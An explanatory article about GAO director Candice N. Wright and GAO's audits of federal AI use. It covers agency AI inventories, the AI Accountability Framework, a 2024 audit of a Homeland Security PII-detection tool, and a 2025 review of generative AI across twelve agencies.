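# Candice N. Wright and GAO's oversight of federal AI use and research

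## Wright's role at GAO and the federal rules on AI use and research

Candice N. Wright is a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO checks whether federal agencies follow the law and run their programs well, and its audits now cover their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Wright's name is on three such audits: one in 2024 of the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, one in 2025 of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) across agencies, and one in 2026 of how agencies buy AI. Agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the last of the three, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

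Wright came to AI late in her career. She joined GAO in July 2004, according to AGA's *Candice Wright*, a speaker biography from an association of government accountants, and led audits on homeland security, government contracts, arms sales to other countries and risks among the companies that supply the US military. She spent part of 2011 on loan to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. She also headed GAO's office in Kabul, Afghanistan, a posting that POGO's *Making the Most of Your Resources* (2021) dates to 2014. She was an acting director by May 2021, when she taught a session for POGO, a watchdog group, on how to work with GAO, and a director by that October.

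Wright's portfolio covers federally funded research, intellectual property protection, and federal efforts to help bring new technologies to market. AI is not listed, but she had worked for years on homeland security and contracting, the settings of two of the three AI audits.

Wright's team is Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), which GAO created in January 2019. It had 49 staff that year and expected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). STAA writes technology assessments, which explain emerging technologies and options for lawmakers, and audits of how agencies run programs. GAO's Innovation Lab produced the AI Accountability Framework, a 2021 set of practices for judging whether an organisation manages an AI system responsibly. A second team, Information Technology and Cybersecurity, also audits AI, so many of GAO's findings on AI don't involve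 Wright.

### How an audit runs

GAO usually starts an audit because a congressional committee asks for one or a statute requires it. GAO receives hundreds of requests a year, and the 2023 defense authorisation act alone called for 158 reviews. The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, can also open an audit without a request.

A GAO audit published in December 2020, with Wright as the contact, illustrates the next steps. It examined how research agencies guard against foreign influence on the university research they fund. The auditors chose the five agencies that provide almost 90 percent of federal research spending at universities, and 11 universities with large grants from them. They read the laws, regulations and conflict-of-interest policies, and interviewed agency officials, university officials and researchers. They found that the policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH),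 the main federal funder of medical research, covered financial conflicts of interest but did not define non-financial ones, such as a second academic post abroad or free laboratory space from a foreign university. GAO recommended that NIH define non-financial conflicts and address them in its policy, and NIH agreed.

Agencies see a draft before publication, and GAO prints their response with the findings. GAO then posts the status of each recommendation on its website. A recommendation stays "open" until GAO confirms that the agency has carried it out or closes it for another reason. Even when an agency agrees with a recommendation, it may take time to act. Four months after the NIH audit, Wright (2021), in *Federal Research*, told a Senate committee that NIH had changed its grant application forms but had not yet updated the policy.

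Each GAO report lists at least one contact, normally a director, who answers questions from Congress and others. The contact is not the sole author. GAO's May 2026 audit of the Small Business Administration, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, credits ten staff members besides its contact, Courtney LaFountain. The AI purchasing audit has two contacts, Wright and William Russell. Being listed as a contact is therefore only weak evidence that someone wrote a particular sentence, though it is good evidence that they are responsible for the report.

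Much the same is true of Wright's public statements. Her April 2021 statement to the Senate is a numbered GAO publication, and she introduced it as a summary of the December 2020 audit. When a GAO director describes a problem at an agency, it is safest to assume that GAO's auditors found it, gathered evidence and gave the agency a chance to object. These statements are therefore a poor guide to the opinions Wright presumably has about federal AI policy.

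### Wright's testimony, and who testifies on AI

The known record contains two testimonies by Wright, both from 2021 and both on foreign influence in federal research. She gave the first, the statement on NIH, to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on April 22. She gave the second, also titled *Federal Research* (2021), to two subcommittees of the House science committee on October 5. That hearing was about risks to research integrity and security, according to its charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Balancing Open Science and Security in the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2021).

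There is no known testimony by Wright on AI. The record may be incomplete, but at the AI hearings that are known, GAO sent other people:

- Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist and a member of STAA, appeared twice. Ariga (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, presented practices for accountable use of AI to the Senate homeland security committee on May 16, 2023. Ariga (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described GAO's own work with the technology to the Committee on House Administration on January 30, 2024.
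- Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, spoke to the Joint Economic Committee on April 9, 2025. Thomas (2025), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, dealt with the data and the skilled staff that agencies need before AI can help them catch fraud. Thomas was a witness again in January 2026.
- Carol Harris, a director in the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, addressed a House subcommittee on September 15, 2025. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, covered AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

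### Recommendations that agencies can refuse

GAO cannot order an agency to do anything. Its long-running disagreement with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates federal science policy, illustrates this well because GAO's request was so small.

A 2019 executive order and later White House guidance gave duties to "implementing agencies", those with the power to regulate AI in their own fields. OSTP and an interagency committee had to decide which agencies those were. In December 2023 GAO recommended that OSTP tell the agencies it had designated, but OSTP declined. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports OSTP's position that the order required it to designate the agencies but not to inform them. GAO still put the recommendation on its list of eight priorities for OSTP. Some agencies had told GAO's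 auditors that they didn't know they had been designated and so were unsure what the guidance required of them.

OSTP may well be right about the wording of the order. GAO's practical argument seems better, because an agency that has not heard of a duty is unlikely to perform it, and telling the agency would take OSTP very little effort. But OSTP could refuse without winning the argument.

Agencies delay GAO's recommendations more often than they reject them. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about federal AI requirements. Ten of the agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position, and two rejected one recommendation. By July 2025, only three agencies, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation, had carried out any, completing four of the 35 between them, according to GAO's *Artificial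 Intelligence* (2025). That is slow progress for 19 months, given how many of the agencies had agreed.

GAO's main recourse is Congress, which can turn advice into law. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Department of Defense's rules for responsible AI, asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar issues.

GAO also depends on agencies for its evidence. When it examined how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, had handled federal data, four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, reported that after 18 months GAO could not be sure whether the public's data had been safe. That audit was not about AI, but OMB and OSTP, the two White House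 offices that matter most for federal AI rules, both declined to meet GAO's auditors for the September 2025 review of those rules. OSTP sent written feedback, but OMB did not respond when GAO asked for comments on the draft.

### The duty to list AI uses

Much of what GAO can check about federal AI starts from the inventories of AI use cases that most agencies must compile each year. A use case is a specific purpose for which an agency uses, or plans to use, an AI system. Agencies publish their inventories and send them to OMB, which issues binding guidance to agencies.

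President Trump created the duty to inventory AI uses in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government. Congress put it into law with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorisation act of December 2022. The Act directs OMB to require each agency head to keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies, and make it public. There are exceptions for privacy and for sensitive law enforcement or national security information.

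The rules around the inventory then changed with the presidency. President Biden issued a broad AI order in October 2023, with more than 100 requirements for agencies, and OMB followed it in March 2024 with a memo on governing AI. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden order and called for a revision of the memo, which OMB replaced with memo M-25-21 in April 2025. The inventory continued, probably because it did not depend on the Biden order. The 2020 order and the act were still in force.

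OMB's guidance is more detailed than the act. It requires agencies to report pilots and systems not yet in full use, along with any retired in the past year. It also has no end date, whereas the act requires inventories only through 2027. Unless Congress extends the act, the requirement will then depend on documents that a president can withdraw without Congress.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) missed this duty for years without ever refusing to comply. GAO found that SBA officials believed they had nothing to report from 2021 to 2023, although the agency was using a machine learning system to look for fraud in pandemic loans. Officials had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 SBA had an internal list of 21 use cases and stated on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why.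 Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

SBA published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, with seven use cases, all at an early stage. GAO recommended that SBA write procedures for the inventory and make clear who is responsible for it, and SBA agreed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO's web page for the audit, listed the recommendation as open. Published inventories can also be wrong, and GAO had reported gaps and errors in other agencies' inventories in December 2023.

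### Ninety-four requirements and ten groups

The inventory is one of many federal AI duties. For the September 2025 review, whose contact was Kevin Walsh rather than Wright, GAO examined five laws, six executive orders and three OMB guidance documents. As of July 2025, it counted 94 current requirements that either applied across the government or affected all of it. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting GAO's figures for the named bodies.

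| Who must act | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President | 1 | Carry out the National AI Initiative |
| OMB | 15 | Issue guidance on AI inventories and review them |
| OSTP | 9 | Set up the National AI Initiative Office |
| Department of Commerce and its AI advisory committee | 10 | Maintain a framework for managing AI risks |
| General Services Administration | 3 | Run a center of expertise on AI |
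| National Science Foundation | 5 | Fund a network of AI research institutes |
| Federal agencies generally | 51 | Appoint a chief AI officer |

The total depends on how the texts are divided into entries, and someone else could reach 70 or 130 from the same texts. The President's single entry covers eight kinds of activity, from research grants to school education, while one staff training program accounts for three of OMB's entries.

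GAO also listed ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI. Seven are OSTP and bodies under it, including the National Science and Technology Council, whose members include cabinet secretaries, and the council's Select Committee on AI, which advises the White House on research priorities. The other three are the General Services Administration's center and two advisory panels with members from outside government.

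The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is the main law on federal AI research. It requires OSTP to set up an interagency committee, which OSTP co-chairs with Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF), rotating each year. The committee must write a strategic plan for AI research, update it at least every three years, and propose a coordinated budget each year. The National AI Initiative Office, which opened inside OSTP in January 2021, provides the committee's staff support. It is also the point of contact for agencies, universities and companies exchanging information on federal AI work.

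NSF's role is more concrete because it funds research. It also runs the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that they could not easily afford. The resource began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the resource permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported in September. According to NSF, a new operations center will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing and data.

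In its September 2025 review, GAO described 94 requirements and ten groups. It did not test whether agencies were meeting the requirements or whether the groups duplicated one another's work, and it made no recommendations. The totals alone therefore do not prove that the system is a mess. Several of the groups, including the Select Committee and a working group that spans 32 agencies, coordinate research as part of their remit. That overlap could be wasteful, or it could be a sensible division between setting priorities and tracking budgets.

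The documented failures are narrower. Some agencies did not know they had duties as AI regulators because OSTP had not told them. In 2023, agencies could not write plans for following OMB's guidance on AI because OMB had not yet issued it. SBA went without a public inventory for years. The count also includes an obsolete duty for a committee under OSTP to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists. In the first two cases, one office was waiting on another, so coordination is a real weakness. The evidence for that comes from particular audits, not from the size of the total.

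No audit under Wright's name of how the government funds and coordinates AI research is known, although the subject seems to fit Wright's portfolio. The closest is a January 2026 study of research security, which lists Wright as sole contact (GAO 2026). It examined how agencies check for risky foreign ties among small businesses that apply for federal research money. SBA had set out 12 best practices in March 2023, but by August 2025 only three were in use at every participating agency.

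GAO may later examine whether the AI requirements work, which the 2025 count did not test. In February 2026 it received a request from the House to review AI laws. Will (2026) reported in October, in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes a goal of assessing how effective AI policy and regulation are.

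## The 2024 audit of Homeland Security's AI inventory and safeguards

In December 2023, two months before Wright's audit of Homeland Security, another GAO team published an audit of AI inventories at 23 large civilian agencies. Its contact was Kevin Walsh, a director in the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team. Twenty of the agencies had reported about 1,200 AI use cases for fiscal year 2022, and three had reported none. The uses included analysing camera and radar data at the border and picking out specimens for planetary rovers to study. Most were only planned, and agencies reported that they were using AI in about 200 cases.

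Only five agencies gave comprehensive information on every use case. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as leaving out what stage a project had reached. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations, 15 of them for agencies to fix their inventories. By July 2025, the latest count known, agencies had completed four of the 35, none of which concerned inventories. Two of the four concerned job-rotation programs at the Office of Personnel Management, and one concerned the Department of Transportation's powers over AI. In the fourth, GAO asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy. GAO closed that recommendation in July 2024 because it judged that President Biden's AI order, since rescinded, served that purpose.

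Some agencies had a reasonable excuse, since they were waiting for new reporting instructions from OMB. But Agriculture, Energy and Interior had all expected to correct their inventories by the end of 2024, and by July 2025 GAO had not confirmed that any of them had done so.

### The AI Accountability Framework

A complete inventory would still not tell an auditor whether an agency runs its AI systems well. GAO published the AI Accountability Framework in June 2021 to help answer that. It drew on a two-day forum with 23 experts in September 2020, a literature review, and interviews with auditors, developers, civil liberties advocates and others. GAO included a practice only if at least two sources had noted its importance. Each practice comes with questions to ask and the types of evidence to collect, grouped under four principles:

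- **Governance:** Does the agency have measurable goals for the system? Who is responsible for it? Did the agency consult the people it affects, and does it comply with the law?
- **Data:** Where did the data used to build the system come from, and how did developers change or label it? Is it accurate, complete and valid?
- **Performance:** Does each part of the system work, and does the whole? How did the agency test it, and how closely do people supervise it?
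- **Monitoring:** How, and how often, will the agency check the system once it is running?

### How a disputed entry passed review

Wright told Federal News Network in 2024 that the Homeland Security audit was GAO's "first attempt" to apply the framework. GAO began the audit in September 2022 under the Comptroller General's own authority, and Wright and Walsh signed the report.

Homeland Security's first AI inventory, in 2022, listed 21 use cases, two of them for cybersecurity. Both were part of Automated Indicator Sharing, a service run by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that passes details of cyber threats between government, companies and foreign partners. One, Automated Scoring and Feedback, is a predictive model that assesses whether other sources back up a reported threat and attaches a confidence score. GAO planned to audit both. In July 2023,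 after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that they had not built the scoring tool as AI.

The department's technology office reviewed 79 use cases submitted by component agencies such as CISA and cut them to 21, removing sensitive systems and pure research projects, among others. The office compared the descriptions with the legal definition of AI and talked to experts in the components, but it let each component make the final decision on whether its own submissions were AI. It also relied on the department's ordinary oversight of IT purchases, which did not address whether a system was AI. When the office asked for revisions, some components did not reply. CISA's engineers told GAO that they did not understand how to remove a system from the list, and the scoring tool was still on the list in November 2023.

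A Federal News Network interviewer asked Wright whether the department was just trying to look as if it was using AI. Wright gave a more innocent explanation, saying that there was "a rush to submit information" and that the people submitting it might lack the background to judge. Wright wanted a separate body to verify what the department's components sent in.

The technology office defended the entry, telling GAO that the scoring tool met the broad definition of AI in the 2020 executive order on inventories. That definition covers systems that learn from data, as well as techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". A predictive model could plausibly qualify, depending on how CISA built it. GAO accepted the view of CISA's staff, and Wright said in the interview that the tool "certainly was not AI". Her statement seems too confident, given that GAO's own framework uses a broader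 notion of AI than the law does.

GAO's criticism of the process is better supported. Two offices in one department disagreed about whether a system was AI, and nobody settled the matter before or after publication. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole inventory, and GAO said only that the case raised questions about the inventory's overall reliability.

### Eleven practices, one system

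That left one system to audit, Automated PII Detection. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. An organisation that reports a cyber threat may include personal details unrelated to the threat. The tool flags possible personal details, and a CISA analyst checks them and removes any that are unnecessary before CISA shares the report.

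Staff originally reviewed every submission with potential personal details by hand, but there were too many. Since 2018 the tool has sent a submission to an analyst only when it detects more than one type of personal information in a single field.

GAO chose 11 framework practices that suited the tool and an early stage of AI adoption. One analyst justified each rating and a second reviewed it. GAO based the ratings on evidence, so "not implemented" means that the agency gave GAO no evidence that it had addressed any of the relevant questions.

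| Principle | Practice | Rating | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear goals | Mostly | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, which was also a goal |
| Governance | Roles and responsibilities | Partially | CISA had general project roles but none specific to the tool |
| Governance | Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted other departments, companies and civil liberties groups |
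| Governance | Technical specifications | Fully | CISA documented them and explained how they served its goals |
| Governance | Legal compliance | Fully | CISA identified the relevant privacy laws and reviewed changes to the service |
| Data | Sources | Not | CISA had no record of the data used to develop the tool |
| Data | Reliability | Not | Officials knew of no assessment of that data |
| Performance | Documentation of components | Mostly | CISA compared several products but did not document how it tuned its choice |
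| Performance | Documentation of the system | Minimally | Only one of five test reports covered the tool's own performance, and those tests came after launch |
| Performance | Human supervision | Fully | Analysts had written procedures to follow |
| Monitoring | Planning | Partially | The monitoring plan covered the wider service but not the tool |

A senior official in the technology office objected that existing processes had not required so much documentation and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. CISA first developed it in 2015, six years before the framework. GAO replied that CISA had updated the tool in May 2022 and that the department's 2020 AI strategy called for continual validation. This is a good answer on testing and monitoring but a weaker one on the original data, because a strategy written in 2020 could not recover records from 2015.

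### Why the missing data records matter

CISA officials told GAO that the development data may have included made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers. They could not be sure because the staff involved were no longer available and CISA keeps records for only three years. The officials still considered the data adequate.

It is hard to know whether they were right. Language tools tend to work best on material that resembles the examples their developers used. For example, if those examples had few foreign names, the tool might miss foreign names in real reports, and CISA could then pass them on to companies and other governments. Analysts might not catch the missed names, because they see only what the tool sends them. False alarms are less serious for privacy, since an analyst can dismiss them, but they slow down warnings about real threats.

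GAO found that CISA lacked the records to show that the tool's data was sound. It did not report that the tool had leaked anyone's details. Wright told Federal News Network that data sources and reliability needed the most attention of all the areas GAO examined. Wright also said that a practical reason to keep records is that staff come and go.

### What Homeland Security did about it

The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said it had already updated its inventory review in the fall of 2023 and would make the review more rigorous, and that CISA would produce the missing metrics, assessments and documents. GAO has since closed all eight as implemented, based on work the department did between September 2024 and January 2025.

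| Recommendation | What the department did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the accuracy of inventory entries | Made a manager in each component responsible for accuracy, with a central review | October 2024 |
| Measure progress toward all the tool's goals | Created metrics, including false detections and time from detection to sharing | September 2024 |
| Define roles and responsibilities | Wrote a document setting out each office's role | January 2025 |
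| Document the sources of the development data | Described how outside partners submit threat data to CISA | January 2025 |
| Assess the reliability of the data | Reviewed data on false detections and speed, and tested varied name and number formats | January 2025 |
| Document how CISA optimises the tool | Wrote procedures for monitoring and improving performance | December 2024 |
| Document testing, limitations and fixes | Wrote test procedures that list reliance on human review as a limitation | October 2024 |
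| Set procedures and frequencies for monitoring | Wrote a monitoring plan that covers the tool | December 2024 |

This is a good record, with one reservation. GAO had asked for the sources of the data that CISA used to develop the tool, but the document that GAO describes in closing the recommendation covers the threat reports that the tool now reads. CISA probably couldn't recover the original data. Testing the tool on a range of names and numbers is a sensible substitute, and arguably a better way for CISA to learn how well the tool works today, but it doesn't show what data the developers used.

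Homeland Security did worse on its three recommendations from the December 2023 audit, all of which were still open in July 2025. One was to complete its inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained in the 2023 edition the department submitted. The size of the job may explain the difference. A complete inventory depends on every component of a very large department, whereas in seven of the eight recommendations from Wright's audit, GAO asked CISA to document or measure a single tool.

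### Inventories in 2026

More recent audits suggest that the problem extends beyond Homeland Security. Wright is not the contact for either of the two 2026 audits that examined inventories. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published an inventory in March 2026, about two months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

Even the new SBA inventory could mislead readers, because it gave 2025 operational dates for all seven of its use cases, while officials told GAO that none yet involved end users or was close to full implementation. SBA had paused its use of AI in March 2025 to review its policies, and in April 2026 the pause still covered everything except these early projects.

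A GAO audit published in March 2026, with James R. McTigue as the contact, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a much larger but incomplete inventory. GAO counted 126 active use cases in it as of June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS had reported in August 2022. Sixty-five of the 126 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from public reporting, so the public could see at most 61.

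GAO reported that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how AI was expected to benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said helped build criminal cases against suspected tax cheats. Omitting these tools is more worrying than omitting a description, because a criminal case can send someone to prison.

Staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools, and GAO found that the agency had no plan for filling the gaps. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and described steps it had planned or begun, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

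According to GAO, the Defense Department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, but its office for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of 10 authorised positions by then (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Covering the same October 2026 audit in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

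### What an inventory can show about safety

An accurate inventory helps auditors and the public find the systems that deserve a closer look. GAO chose the two Homeland Security tools from the department's published list, which it could not have done with the missing IRS tools.

However, an inventory entry is poor evidence that a system is safe. Homeland Security correctly listed Automated PII Detection as AI, but the listing did not show that CISA had lost track of the data behind it. GAO learned that by interviewing officials and reading test reports during a 17-month audit that assessed one tool. Agencies reported about 3,600 use cases for 2025, according to FedScoop, so GAO can examine only a small fraction of them this closely, and agencies will have to do most of the checking themselves.

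The scoring tool poses the same risks whether or not it counts as AI. A wrong confidence score could lead a company to ignore a real cyber threat. Removing the tool from the inventory would make the list more accurate in GAO's view, but the tool would then get less scrutiny.

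## The 2025 review of generative AI at federal agencies

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), published that July, was the next AI report with Wright's name on it. It is far broader than the Homeland Security audit but shallower, covering hundreds of AI uses at a dozen agencies without testing any of them. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey had asked GAO to describe what agencies were doing with generative AI. Wright and Kevin Walsh signed the report and were its contacts. Wright's team, STAA, led the work, according to *Federal Use of Generative AI*, a project entry from EPTA, a network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology.

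The review ran from June 2024 to July 2025. GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, and counted the uses in the inventories of all but the Department of Defense, which is exempt from some of the inventory rules. The auditors read the names and summaries of the entries to find possible generative uses, then asked each agency to correct the list. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its figure is GAO's own count. GAO also interviewed officials at all 12 agencies about their difficulties and policies, and compared their answers with published research.

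### From 32 uses to 282

The 11 agencies reported 571 AI uses of all kinds in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6 percent of the total to 25 percent. GAO broke the figures down by agency:

| Agency | All AI, 2023 | All AI, 2024 | Generative, 2023 | Generative, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 157 | 271 | 7 | 116 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 1 | 27 |
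| Homeland Security | 41 | 183 | 5 | 36 |
| Interior | 38 | 180 | 0 | 26 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 16 | 26 |
| Commerce | 49 | 57 | 1 | 17 |
| State | 31 | 51 | 1 | 18 |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| National Science Foundation | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

HHS alone added 109 generative uses, more than two-fifths of the increase. Other kinds of AI grew too, from 539 uses to 828.

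Agencies classed 171 of the 282 generative AI uses (61 percent) as internal support, such as improving written text, finding information and summarising reports. Another 41 (15 percent) were for government services and 26 (9 percent) for health and medicine.

These categories are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. Under government services, GAO described a system the immigration service was developing to translate documents and one at the National Institutes of Health to label images in a medical library. A mistranslation could damage someone's immigration case, while a wrong label would mostly make an image harder to find.

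GAO highlighted two health tools. VA was developing one to automate parts of medical imaging, including analysing the images and writing summary diagnostic reports. HHS had one that searches publications and other sources for signs of poliovirus in places previously thought to be free of it, to help contain outbreaks. GAO took the expected benefits from the agencies' inventory entries and gave no accuracy figures for either tool. Errors in the polio tool are probably easier to catch, since an official can check the publication, while a doctor would have to look at the scan again.

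Most of the 282 uses were not yet working tools. Agencies had only "initiated" 84 of them, meaning they had documented a need and a purpose, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. Agencies were testing 46 and operating 69, and they had retired or were retiring eight.

### What the growth figures can support

The number of generative AI entries in agencies' inventories rose ninefold from 2023 to 2024, but most of the 2024 entries were plans or unfinished projects. GAO's web page for the review therefore overstates the growth when it says that agencies' use of generative AI increased ninefold. GAO did not break down the 2023 entries by stage, so the exact growth in working tools is unknown. At most 32 generative tools could have been in operation in 2023, compared with 69 in 2024, so working uses at least doubled if the inventories were roughly complete.

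The agencies' inventories may not have been complete. GAO found duplicate entries and empty fields, and nine of the 11 agencies still had open recommendations from 2023 to correct their inventories. GAO judged the data good enough for a general overview. That seems fair for a change this large, but not for comparing two agencies whose inventories differ by only a few entries.

GAO picked agencies because they had reported generative AI, so the 25 percent share is weak evidence about the rest of the government. The selection could include agencies that started using generative AI in 2024 but excluded those with none in either year.

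Energy's total fell from 178 uses to 79 and NASA's from 33 to 18. Officials at both agencies attributed the declines to a clarified definition of research and development in the 2024 reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded most research and development, which it defined broadly enough to include devising new applications. Without Energy and NASA, the total for the other nine agencies nearly triples, from 360 to 1,013, while the total for all eleven nearly doubles. The generative share for 2024 is 25 percent with or without the two agencies.

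A count of use cases also does not measure how much people use AI, because one entry might be a tool for a single office or a chatbot for a whole department. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of major agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories could therefore understate how widely generative AI has spread, even though they overstate the number of finished tools.

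### The 2025 inventory

The latest federal inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half.

Published growth rates for federal AI uses in 2025 differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The 1,757 figure appears to be an earlier count, so 69 percent is the better figure. The two articles also differ on the number of agencies, 56 against 41. The other 15 may have met the reporting rules by telling OMB that they don't use AI.

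Even 69 percent is too high as a measure of new activity. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not made major changes to its strategy or its use of AI. It had started to list research projects that it previously left out. Energy's total also rose again, to 340. The reason is probably OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which still excluded basic and applied research but told agencies to list research meant to produce AI for their own use. Without NASA in either year, the growth is about 50 percent.

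The same guidance makes it hard to update GAO's figure of 282. It lets agencies report 20 common uses, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code, collectively instead of office by office. Many of the internal support uses that GAO counted in 2024 were of this kind. A 2025 total for generative AI uses could therefore fall even if more employees were using the tools.

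OMB made an exception for "high-impact" AI, its category for uses that may significantly affect matters such as people's privacy or access to benefits. Agencies must list each of these uses separately, and they reported 445 for 2025, including 215 at VA. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards, a figure that matters more than the growth rate to anyone worried about harm from federal AI. The safeguards may exist, but the public can't tell from the inventory.

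### What agencies said was holding them back

Officials at the 12 agencies gave GAO these reasons, among others:

| Difficulty | Agencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 | VA said privacy rules can stop agencies from sharing information about AI risks |
| Technical resources | 8 | Defense and NASA lacked the computing power for some research |
| Funding | 7 | OPM cited the cost of hiring experts |
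| Skilled staff | 6 | Agencies compete with private companies for the same people |
| Keeping rules on acceptable use current | 6 | GSA said new developments may outpace its rules |
| Biased or false outputs | 5 | Systems can produce statements that are plausible but false |
| Data security requirements | 5 | Strict rules may prevent research in some areas |
| Opaque systems | 2 | Defense and NASA said users may trust outputs too much |

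Three agencies also reported delays in buying generative AI products.

GAO reported that, according to officials at 10 agencies, existing federal policy "may not account for or could present obstacles to" adopting generative AI. That wording combines two complaints, that the policy has gaps and that it hinders adoption, and GAO did not say how many agencies made each. Agencies that see gaps might want more rules, while those that see obstacles might want fewer, so the figure is weak evidence that the government should loosen its rules on AI.

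HHS had by far the most uses of generative AI, but it was one of the two agencies not among the 10. Its officials may have found ways to work within federal policy, or they may just not have raised the subject, but the policy did not stop HHS from planning many uses.

GAO recorded the officials' views without testing whether the obstacles were real. GAO's later audit, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026; contact Marisol Cruz Cain), gives some support to the idea that there are gaps. A panel of experts that GAO consulted on AI and privacy identified 10 challenges for agencies, and GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of them as of January 2026.

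### Writing policies while the rules changed

By the July 2025 report, all of the 12 agencies except OPM had told GAO that they had guidelines on acceptable use of generative AI. All 12 trained staff on handling federal information when using it and restricted its use in some way. For example, Homeland Security and GSA allowed only publicly available information in commercial tools, and VA banned sensitive data in public web-based services. These limits reduce the risk of a leak but also rule out some of the work for which the tools would be most useful.

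Agencies disagreed on whether generative AI needs its own rules. Energy wrote a guide to the particular risks of generative AI, such as false outputs, deepfakes and copyright infringement. Defense, Interior and the National Science Foundation managed its risks with the same policies they used for other AI. OPM and Energy told GAO that they drew on its AI Accountability Framework.

White House policy changed during the review. Agencies told GAO that they had used President Biden's AI order and OMB's 2024 memo on governing AI, but neither was still in effect by April 2025. The replacement memo required agencies to write a generative AI policy with safeguards and oversight, and all 12 said they were working on its requirements, so some of what GAO recorded about their policies would soon be out of date. The complaints about existing rules probably stayed relevant longer, because many concerned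 older law and policy on privacy, cybersecurity and buying technology, which the new memo did not replace.

### A report without recommendations

GAO made no recommendations in the July 2025 report. The senators had asked for a description, and grading agencies against White House guidance would have been hard because the guidance changed 10 months into the work. A report like this gives Congress a common set of facts before it decides whether to change a law, hold a hearing or ask for a more thorough audit. For example, a senator who reads that HHS has 116 uses of generative AI might ask GAO to examine one of them.

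The drawback of a report without recommendations is that agencies don't have to act or say whether they agree, and GAO has nothing to track. Of the 14 agencies and offices that received the draft, ten had no comments, three sent technical corrections, and OMB did not respond.

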